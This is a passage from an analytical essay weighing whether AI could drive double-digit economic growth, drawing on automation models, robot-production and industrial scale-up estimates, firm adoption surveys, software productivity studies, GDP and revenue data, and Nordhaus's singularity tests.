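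The paper measures growth as a change in the logarithm of GDP, so its figure of 15.4% a year equals an ordinary increase of about 16.6%, which doubles the economy every 4.5 years. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* and Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* both give this doubling time but round the growth rate to 15%. An economy that grew by an ordinary 15% a year would take about five years to double.

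Forecasts of GDP in 2030 cause similar confusion. At the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark mentioned the extreme scenario's GDP of $44 trillion. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) describes this as a rise of almost 50%. That rise is measured from the present, so it includes growth that would have happened without AI as well as the 32% that AI contributes.

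Anthropic reports that some economists who read a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what the data show. GDP statistics won't resolve this disagreement soon, because almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. The scenarios should differ earlier in the share of work done with AI.

### What double-digit growth would take

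The simple model of free tasks also provides a common scale for comparing Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5% growth with the forecasts they criticise. Suppose the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, and AI provides the rest by making tasks free. The last two columns of the table show how many tasks AI would have to take over within 15 years.

| Yearly growth for 15 years | Size of the economy (today = 1) | Tasks made free, if σ is 0.5 | Tasks made free, if σ is 0.25 |
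|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 2 | 18% | 26% |
| 10% | 4.2 | 43% | 57% |
| 16.6% | 10 | 63% | 78% |

These shares are only a guide. The true shares could be higher because AI won't do any task for free, but investment in new capital would lower them. Still, they imply that even Moll and Imas's own forecast requires a lot of automation. If σ is 0.5, AI would have to take over roughly a fifth of all work to meet their forecast, and roughly two-fifths to produce 10% growth.

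Korinek and colleagues classify the jobs of 62% of US workers as cognitive, including management, sales and office work. Growth of 10% would then require AI to take over about 70% of cognitive work, or over 90% if σ is 0.25. A tenfold rise in output would require AI to take over all cognitive work and, with the lower σ, much physical work too. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* warns that robots able to fix a leaking toilet or look after toddlers may be as hard to build as human-level software. Epoch AI's best reply is that growth can accelerate a lot before AI can do everything, as it does in GATE. That reply holds for 10% growth, but not for the sustained 30% growth that Davidson calls explosive. With σ at 0.5, making all cognitive work free would multiply output about sevenfold, but the extra growth would then stop unless machines could also do physical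 work.

The work AI takes over also has to stay valuable. Moll and Imas doubt that people will keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, and the example of the two halves of the economy shows why that would slow growth. Understanding AI adds that people may prefer a human for many services even when a machine could provide them, which would keep AI out of part of the economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* argues that bottlenecks limit how far output can rise, but that the limit may be very high and the economy could still grow fast on the way there. The table partly supports this, since lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the share of tasks needed for 10% growth from 43% to 57%, which makes such growth harder but not impossible.

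Automation must also be fast to produce double-digit growth. If AI took 40 years to make all cognitive work free, the sevenfold rise would add only about 5% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think rapid automation is plausible once AI can substitute broadly for people, but firms may take decades to adopt AI, as the lags with earlier technologies suggest. Anyone who expects double-digit growth by 2040 has to believe that AI will greatly shorten those lags.

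An economy growing at this speed needs to build capital just as quickly. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu points out that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. They must have built factories, roads and power stations very quickly. But they were mostly copying existing technology, so their growth shows that fast construction is possible but is little evidence of how fast a leading economy can find new things worth building.

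Finally, governments would have to allow this automation. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, and conclude that none decisively rules it out. But regulation could still make such growth unlikely, and even rules limited to a few fields could slow growth. Suppose AI could take over the 43% of tasks needed for 10% annual growth, but rules in medicine, law and education protected jobs that made up 10 of those 43 percentage points. Growth over the 15 years would fall to about 7.6% a year.

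## Engineering estimates of how fast physical production can grow

Most growth models treat capital as a single quantity measured in dollars. This hides the fact that even perfect software needs chips and electricity to run, and machines and buildings to produce anything outside a computer. A company can copy a robot's software in minutes, but it has to manufacture every robot. How fast it can make them depends on factories and supply chains, so physical production could grow much more slowly than AI improves.

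In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how fast AI could expand physical production. They expect AI to direct human workers first, since people already have capable hands and good robots are scarce. They think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and automated factories using roughly today's technology could build a copy of themselves about once a year. With far more advanced technology, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Physics allows such speeds, since some living things already grow this fast. One reader of the forum version points out that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days. This is weak evidence about the first decade of an industrial explosion, because industry must also build large infrastructure such as power stations.

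### How long an automated economy takes to copy itself

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more detailed estimate from input-output tables, which record what each of 402 US industries buys from every other. Other tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all human work but invent nothing new. The economy's fastest sustainable growth rate is then the largest *g* at which every good satisfies

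output = amount used up in production + amount needed to replace worn-out capital + *g* × amount tied up in capital

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that the growth rate *g* would be 0.79 a year if factories ran nearly around the clock, so output would double every ten and a half months. If factories kept their current hours, *g* would be 0.56 and output would double every 15 months.

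This is much faster than in the previous section's simple capital model, where an economy that reinvested everything would take about three years to double. Much of the difference probably arises because US capital includes a lot of housing, shops and offices, which don't help make more machines, while Binder's economy concentrates on machinery, metals, energy and construction.

Binder calculates that replacing workers is cheap. A $30,000 robot that works every hour of the year, in place of people paid $30 an hour, does about $260,000 of work and pays for itself in six weeks. If matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. In Part 1, at current factory hours, a tenfold increase in these costs lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to just over two years,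 although Binder writes that even an increase of that size would not affect growth significantly.

Other assumptions matter about as much. If owners reinvested only half of output, the economy would double every 20 months. Switching from fossil fuels to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. But *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* redesigns production for an economy without human workers and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

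All of these estimates assume complete automation. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder reckons that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that most workers could learn the remaining task, but few could if it were repairing chip-making machines.

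The Foundation for American Innovation also doubts that anyone would want to reinvest so much. It argues that if owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Binder expects competition between countries and between companies to keep reinvestment high. An arms race could keep it high, but it is less clear that ordinary consumer demand would.

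### The first doubling is the slowest

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow this fast immediately. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift toward making machines industry by industry. Production of machinery and metals can double within months because it starts small. Electric utilities grow more slowly because they are already large and power stations take a lot of capital to build.

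If owners reinvest half of output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. Growth averages about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. Binder doesn't convert physical output into GDP, because prices would change too much, so these rates aren't directly comparable with Davidson's 30% threshold. But they suggest that several years could pass between full automation and the fastest growth, even if everything went well.

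### From thousands of robots to a billion

Counting robots is easier than measuring a whole economy. If the world had 10,000 capable robots, reaching a billion would take a 100,000-fold increase, or about 16.6 doublings. That would take about 17 years at one doubling a year and about 8 years at two.

The current stock is probably larger. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* puts installations at 16,000 for that year, and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped over 38,000 more in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of about 54,000.

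| Starting stock | Number | OOM to a billion | Years at one doubling a year | Years at two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number example | 10,000 | 5.0 | 17 | 8 |
| Humanoids installed or shipped since January 2025 | 54,000 | 4.3 | 14 | 7 |
| Humanoids from 2025 in real-world use | 2,000 | 5.7 | 19 | 9 |
| All industrial robots | 5 million | 2.3 | 8 | 4 |

The third row uses an estimate by Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, that companies put only about 10% of the roughly 20,000 humanoids made in 2025 to real-world use. Even these may not count as capable. Carmakers testing humanoids typically use fewer than ten, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, and customers bought many others to collect training data for AI. The right starting count would be all 54,000 if better software could make existing robots capable, but almost zero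 if capable robots needed new hands or joints.

The last row is the least useful, though it looks the most promising. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025. At that rate, the stock would take about 61 years to reach a billion robots.

Production of humanoid robots is growing far faster, with output doubling about every six months between 2022 and 2025. In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière warn against relying on this trend because it starts from a few hundred machines and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Market forecasters also expect growth to slow. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) cites a forecast of nearly 60,000 shipments in 2026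 and 500,000 in 2030, which implies a doubling every 16 months. But that forecast doesn't assume a sudden leap in what robots can do, which would greatly increase demand.

### How fast factories have expanded before

Denain and Rivière estimate how a sudden rise in demand could affect output by looking at earlier surges, most of them in wartime. The table shows how many times larger output became each year.

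| Product | Before the surge | During it | Doubling time during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 time | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 time | 1.7 times | 16 months |
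| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |

None of the Second World War production surges lasted long enough to match an increase from 54,000 robots to a billion. Even at the growth rate of US tank production, that increase of 4.3 OOM would take six and a half years, and the United States was at war for less than four. Output fell sharply when the demand disappeared.

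Solar power has kept growing for much longer. The world had roughly 1 gigawatt of solar panels in 2000 and about 2,000 gigawatts in 2024, a rise of 3.3 orders of magnitude, but each doubling took more than two years on average. Computing power for the largest AI training runs has doubled about every six months since GPT-4. That growth comes partly from better chips and from companies using more of them in a single run, so it overstates how fast chip production has grown.

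In the most comparable surges, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Denain and Rivière apply that range to robots, but it may be too high for products that are already growing quickly. Most of the surges began when output was growing slowly or not at all, so factories may have had more room to speed up. Only US tank production was growing about as fast before its surge as production of four-legged robots is now.

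If robots suddenly became useful enough to set off such a surge at the end of 2027, the historical speed-up would imply production of 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for the time to build factories and make parts, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million unlikely unless things go unusually well. If the world had 10 million capable robots by then and the number doubled every year, it would reach a billion after 6.6 doublings, in mid-2037.

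Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is much more optimistic. He suggests that converting car factories and other existing industry might allow the world to make a billion robots a year within five years, because the amount of material would be comparable. But robots also need parts that cars don't. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculations has six planetary reducers, precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to move a limb. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 robots, so a billion robots would need 2,000 times as many. Denain and Rivière think even a strong surge in demand would raise their output only 10- to 30-fold by 2030, so reaching Todd's figure would probably require a different joint design.

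Cost is less of an obstacle. Todd starts from a price of about $100,000 per robot and production of 10,000 robots a year, and assumes that each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, as happened with solar panels. The price would then fall to Binder's $30,000 once production reached about 420,000 a year. But in other industries each doubling has cut costs by anywhere from 5% to 40%, and at 5% the price would fall far more slowly.

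### Which delays money can shorten

Binder's model of the transition helps distinguish a shortage of money from a shortage of time. The table shows how many years utilities take to double after full automation. The delay is the time between investing in new capital and being able to use it.

| Share of output reinvested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
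| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |

Raising reinvestment from 30% to 50% saves about a year, while removing a one-year delay saves about three years. Reinvesting more than about 70% makes no further difference, because the industries that make machinery and power stations can't expand any faster.

Spending more can speed up factory construction, but only to a point. According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and might take 6 to 9 with unlimited spending. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, though companies could convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Finding workers should be easier. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take around 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Investment should also be effective at increasing gearbox production,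 which needs neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chip-making.

Limits on raw materials would also mostly raise prices. Companies would have to dig lower-grade ores, and Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne. Mining is such a small part of the economy that this would lower his estimated growth rate of 0.79 by only about 0.02. Oil is the exception, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Companies could make liquid fuel from coal or gas instead, or electrify, but either would require building another large industry.

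Whether money can speed up chip production is more disputed. Binder argues that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so companies could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. A commenter on Part 1 replies that extra spending may not be enough to expand such a complex industry so quickly, and another cites computer memory as an example of a supply crunch. A third suggests that the machines that print the finest circuits may be the hardest part to expand, and that older kinds of chip would be easier. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* suggests that if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, faster chip manufacturing might contribute less than 1% of the growth in AI's capabilities. That scenario leaves out robots, so it doesn't directly test Binder's argument about a fully automated economy. It is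 closer to the first years after AI masters office work, when people would still have to build the chip factories.

Electricity is probably the tightest physical limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that, with current technology, energy production limits growth more than any other industry. Part 1 assumes that each robot uses about 1 kilowatt, so a billion robots running around the clock would draw 1,000 gigawatts, and the computers controlling them would need about 400 more. Together, that is about two-fifths of the electricity the world now generates. The figure for computers is very uncertain, because estimates of the computation needed to match a brain differ by a factor of 10,000. If matching a brain took a hundred times as much computation as Binder assumes, the computers alone would need more than ten times the world's present electricity supply, unless chips or software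 became far more efficient.

Power companies are already struggling with a much smaller increase. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* counts hundreds of planned US data centres that would each need more than 300 megawatts, many of them over 1 gigawatt. Developers often expect to finish them in two or three years, and utilities have never had to meet so much new demand so quickly. The utilities' suppliers, workforce and regulations are set up for demand that barely grows. Higher prices can attract suppliers and workers, but a developer can't pay a regulator to approve a connection sooner.

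Governments can also keep robots out directly. TechRepublic reports that US rules now generally prevent companies from importing or selling new models of foreign-made advanced robots, though existing models are unaffected and conditional approvals are possible. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Binder argues that such barriers won't stop an industrial explosion, because it could start in any country that allows it, and other countries would then have a strong incentive to follow. Even if he is right, the United States could start years after China, because it would have to build its own robot industry first and new factories take longer to build there.

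## What adoption, revenue and productivity data show so far

Firms can use AI software without waiting for robots or new power stations, so economists can already measure how many firms use it, what it changes at work and whether national output has risen. So far, the measured effect gets smaller at each step from use to output.

### How many firms use AI

The most useful US series comes from a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Tran (2026) reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that the share was 22% by the end of July, 4 percentage points higher than at the start of the year.

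Earlier figures aren't comparable with these. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the survey used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks like drafting emails. In November 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) puts mid-2025 adoption at around 9% under the old question, so a chart joining the two series would show adoption doubling within months, largely because of the new wording.

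The question's wording affects the estimate even more when firms are weighted by employment. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used this weighting and estimated adoption at 11%, down one percentage point. The employment-weighted figure from the new question was 32%. Mint interpreted the fall as a sign of surprisingly weak demand for AI, but the renewed rise in 2026 counts against that.

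Extending the recent rise in adoption gives a wide range of dates for when half of US firms will use AI. If adoption keeps growing by 4 percentage points every seven months, it will reach half by autumn 2030. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will get there by the end of 2028. An S-shaped curve, on which growth slows as fewer firms remain to adopt, gives mid-2029. Firms expect adoption to rise a further 3 percentage points within six months of July, and such expectations have recently been accurate, according to TechInformed (2026). In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

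Measured adoption also varies widely depending on who is surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that use AI with a November 2025 survey of individuals, in which about 41% used generative AI for work. According to TechInformed, a third survey found that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. Much of the gap arises because most firms are small, and small firms are less likely to use AI. The Census Bureau found that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in spring 2026, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer.

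None of these figures measures how much work AI does. Tran cites a February Census survey in which about half of the businesses using AI appeared not to use it for any of the tasks listed. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey in which 86% of small businesses used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Those businesses had all taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they aren't typical, but many other businesses have probably also tried AI without reorganising around it.

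The Census count of firms using AI is doubling about every two years. In the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, the share of all work done with AI doubles every 28 months in the modest scenario and every 9.5 months in the extreme one. Firm adoption is therefore growing at close to the modest pace, but firms that already use AI could be giving it much more work, which would not show up in the Census count.

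### Comparison with personal computers and the internet

The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* cites national survey evidence that generative AI is spreading as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s. Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market* describes research that found it spreading faster. In that research, almost 40% of Americans had used generative AI, and 23% of employed people had used it at work in the previous week.

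In terms of access, AI is probably more like the internet than the personal computer, because it needs so little new equipment. Personal computers were expensive, and people who bought one probably intended to use it a lot, whereas many people can try a chatbot for free, so equal adoption rates don't imply equal amounts of use.

The same researchers estimated that AI saved workers 1.4% of all working hours. If workers used all of that time productively, and labour accounts for a little over half of costs, total factor productivity would rise by about 0.75%. That would already exceed the 0.66% Acemoglu expected over ten years. But workers may misjudge how much time they save or spend it on something other than extra work, so 0.75% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, and it covers only the AI use the researchers measured.

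### A company that doubled its developers' output

AI has spread furthest in computer programming, so its effects should show there first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity with AI within a year, and he measured productivity in merged pull requests. These are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review and the company accepts.

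The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output changed little when the company announced the target. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

Some of the doubling may have had other causes. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months as a control group. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet started, put the gain at 14–18%, and the higher of these estimates was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use, but the size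 of the gain is clearly less certain than its direction.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had split up their work to meet the target. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022, but a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This may help explain why METR's 2025 experiment found that AI slowed down experienced programmers working on mature projects. Many firms depend on old software, so they may gain less than this company did.

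Reviewers also had more code to check. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each roughly doubled. It coped mainly by using AI to review code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, but that is a crude measure of quality and would miss problems that take longer to appear.

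The company had unlimited AI budgets, many new projects and pressure from management, so conditions were close to a best case. It still took most of a year to double a measure of activity, and He and colleagues could not tell how much the added code was worth to customers.

### From lines of code to software people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the effect further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

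| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

A 17-fold increase in code led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found that, across four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, the number of new apps had risen but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, but only the second implies that usage will catch up by itself.

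Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that comes after it. At that elasticity, output in the simple model of free tasks rises by 30% when AI takes over about 18% of the work. The releases are therefore consistent with AI having taken over less than a fifth of software production, even though the volume of code alone would suggest that AI had transformed it.

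The date when AI becomes very good at one task may therefore be a poor guide to when output will rise, because the slowest remaining step limits output. Developers might soon automate the later steps too, as the company with the doubling target did with code review. But then another step, such as deciding what to build or persuading people to use it, is likely to become the limit. A forecaster should watch for the gap between code and releases to narrow, since more code alone would do little to raise output.

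Both studies are limited evidence about the whole economy. GitHub and the app marketplaces don't include most of the software that firms write for themselves, where the gains might be larger. Software is also the most advanced use of generative AI, and other industries may see smaller gains for some time.

### Productivity in the national statistics

US labour productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew at 3.7% while hours worked barely changed. But quarterly rates are volatile, and over the full year productivity rose by 2.1%.

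Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. AI can't explain all of this speedup, because it began three years before the release of ChatGPT. Growth in the latest year was also no faster than the average since 2019, whereas it should be rising above that average if AI were starting to accelerate the economy.

These figures could easily hide a modest effect of AI. If the 1.4% of hours saved had built up over three years, it would have added about 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) recently revised its estimate for one quarter by more than that, from 1.4% to 2.1%. Firms may also be spending time on reorganisation that the statistics don't count as investment, as in the productivity J-curve.

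Most executives say AI has not yet affected their firms' productivity. The Japanese technology site @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) summarises a survey of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. US executives expected 2.3%, or almost 0.8 percentage points a year, which is close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate and far below what double-digit growth would require. Executives know their own firms well, but may be no better than anyone else at predicting what AI will be able to do by 2028.

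### How much AI investment adds to GDP

Spending on an AI data centre counts towards GDP as investment while it is being built, before anyone uses it and even if its owner never makes a profit. Strong growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence that AI is making other industries more productive.

Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US economic growth in 2025 ranged from about zero to most of the growth, mainly because the United States imports so much of the equipment. When a company buys an imported server, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, so the two cancel out in GDP.

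The direct contribution of AI investment to growth depends on how much of the spending goes on imports, which don't count towards GDP. Suppose a $30 trillion economy grows by 2%, or $600 billion, while annual spending on AI equipment and data centres rises by $400 billion. Someone who looks only at investment would credit AI with two-thirds of growth. If half of the extra spending went on imports, the direct contribution would be $200 billion, or a third of growth. If nine-tenths did, it would be $40 billion, or 7%.

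Even the lower figures don't show what would have happened without AI. Investors might have put the money into something else, in which case AI's true contribution would be smaller. Rising share prices may have encouraged people to spend more, which would make the contribution larger.

The same problem affects the latest data. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts real GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter. Sales to American consumers and private investors, which include imported goods, grew faster, at 5.8%. An Oxford Economics economist quoted in RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) attributes the growth partly to a "rampant AI boom" and expects growth next year to rely increasingly on investment.

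This growth rate may not last, and it may be revised again. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that the increase from the first estimate of 3.4% came largely from revised software prices. Chinn's *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (2026) cites a real-time model estimate of 2.9% growth for the following quarter. A single quarter above 4% is therefore weak evidence for Moll and Imas's baseline forecast of 4–5% growth for 15 years.

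### Extrapolating AI revenue

Revenue seems to avoid some of these problems, because it measures what customers will pay for AI. Mint put AI revenue at about $50 billion a year in late 2025, and the revenue needed to justify the industry's planned investment at about $650 billion. Current figures are usually run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. They often come from companies or unnamed sources and are unaudited.

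The extrapolation divides how far revenue still has to grow, in orders of magnitude (OOM), by how many OOM it grows each year. US GDP is about $30 trillion, so 10% of it is $3 trillion, which is 1.8 OOM above $50 billion. If revenue had tripled to $150 billion in the following year, 1.3 OOM would remain. The table uses these two round starting points and several possible growth rates.

| Revenue each year, compared with the year before | OOM a year | Years to $3 trillion from $50 billion | Years from $150 billion |
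|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.18 | 10.1 | 7.4 |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| 3 times | 0.48 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 times | 0.70 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The target rises with GDP. At the latest growth rate of 6.2% before adjusting for inflation, this would add only about two months to the 2.7 years in the table.

A slowdown in revenue growth would matter far more. Suppose revenue triples from $150 billion in the first year, and each year's growth, measured in orders of magnitude, is a third smaller than the last. Revenue would then multiply by 3, 2.1, 1.6 and so on, and would take almost six years to reach $3 trillion. If each year's growth were instead half the last, revenue would level off at about $1.35 trillion, or 4.5% of today's GDP. Fast growth from a small base almost always slows, so the dates in the table are best read as lower bounds unless growth speeds up.

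Revenue growth slows when sellers run out of budgets to draw on. AI companies can first compete for money that firms already spend on software, but $3 trillion would have to come mostly from payrolls or new spending. Workers receive about 53% of US business output, so if 10% of GDP shifted from wages to AI companies, workers would lose roughly a fifth of their pay. Competition could also slow revenue growth by lowering prices, even if people used far more AI, and revenue would then understate AI's effect on the economy.

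Revenue can also overstate AI's effect on the economy. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months (1.3 orders of magnitude, or OOM), while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold (0.2 OOM). If AI revenue reached 10% of GDP, AI would be a very large industry, but the economy wouldn't necessarily grow quickly. Some of the leading AI companies' revenue also comes from abroad, so comparing all of it with US GDP overstates AI's share of the American economy.

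### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching explosion

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus designed a set of tests for whether the economy is nearing a "singularity", a point after which computers and AI make growth accelerate sharply. In his model, reaching that point depends on whether information technology can easily replace other inputs, including labour.

Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations. The number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income, and growth speeds up even though technology improves at a constant rate.

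A simplified version shows how slowly this can start. If all capital improves by 10% a year and the capital stock grows as fast as output, then

growth rate = 10% × capital's share of income / labour's share

If capital improves by 10% a year, the economy grows by 5% a year when capital's share of income is a third, 10% when it is half and 30% when it is three-quarters. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25, capital's share takes about 20 years to rise from a third to a half, and another 20 to reach three-quarters. The real economy grows far more slowly because most capital, such as housing, doesn't improve that fast. But the example shows why a rising capital share could be a sign of explosive growth decades before it arrives.

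The model makes several predictions that statisticians can check. The table compares three of them with recent US data.

| Indicator | If an explosion were approaching | Latest US figures |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Keeps rising | 2.2% a year since 2019, up from 1.5%; 2.1% in the latest year |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Labour's share is 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947 |
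| Wage growth | Keeps rising | Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% in the latest year |

Information technology should also make up a growing share of the capital stock. Hanson reports that Nordhaus tested six predictions in the 2015 version and found trends in the opposite direction for four of them. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing when it should have been rising. A forum summary of the paper, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, concludes from these results that no such break is likely before 2100.

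Nordhaus published the final version of his paper in 2021, before the current wave of AI, and the productivity result now looks less clear. Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but its growth isn't visibly accelerating. Labour's falling share of income fits his model, but higher profit margins could cause the same fall without machines replacing workers. Revisions to the share are also nearly as large as its recent changes. BLS (2026) first put it at 52.8% in the second quarter, and must have revised that figure upward if 53.0% is a record low. Wages fit the model worst. In the simulation, they grow about four-fifths as fast as output per worker, but over the past year real pay grew only about half as fast as productivity.

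### What should move first

Investment should rise before the other national figures, and it already has. But companies invest because they expect AI to be profitable, so a boom would look much the same whether or not they are right. The next change should be in how much work firms give to AI, particularly work that nobody checks. Measuring how much each firm uses AI would show this better than counting the firms that have tried it.

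If fast growth were near, the later stages of production should start catching up with the earlier ones. In software, releases and use would rise almost as fast as the amount of code written. Other industries with a lot of office work, such as insurance and accounting, should start producing much more with the same staff, or charging much less. These changes would appear in company accounts and industry statistics before they were large enough to affect national productivity. AI research might speed up even earlier, but that could happen inside a few companies without any change elsewhere.

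An acceleration from AI would show up later in national productivity, and GDP would be among the last measures to reflect it. Suppose AI-using industries made up 10% of the economy and their output suddenly grew by 30% a year while everything else grew by 2%. National growth would be only 4.8%, which is not far above the latest quarter's rate and could also result from a construction boom. So far, the indicators that should move earlier, such as software releases and the use of new apps, also show little sign of an acceleration.

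## What surveys, bets and market prices imply

The economic data don't yet show whether AI will speed up growth, so forecasters also look at what informed people expect and how they bet or invest. Survey respondents usually lose nothing by being wrong. Bettors and investors can lose money, but their choices depend on more than what they think will happen.

### Five groups forecast growth to 2050

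The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which Ezra Karger of the Chicago Fed and 14 co-authors ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They analysed answers from 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average to complete.

Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

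- Slow progress: AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
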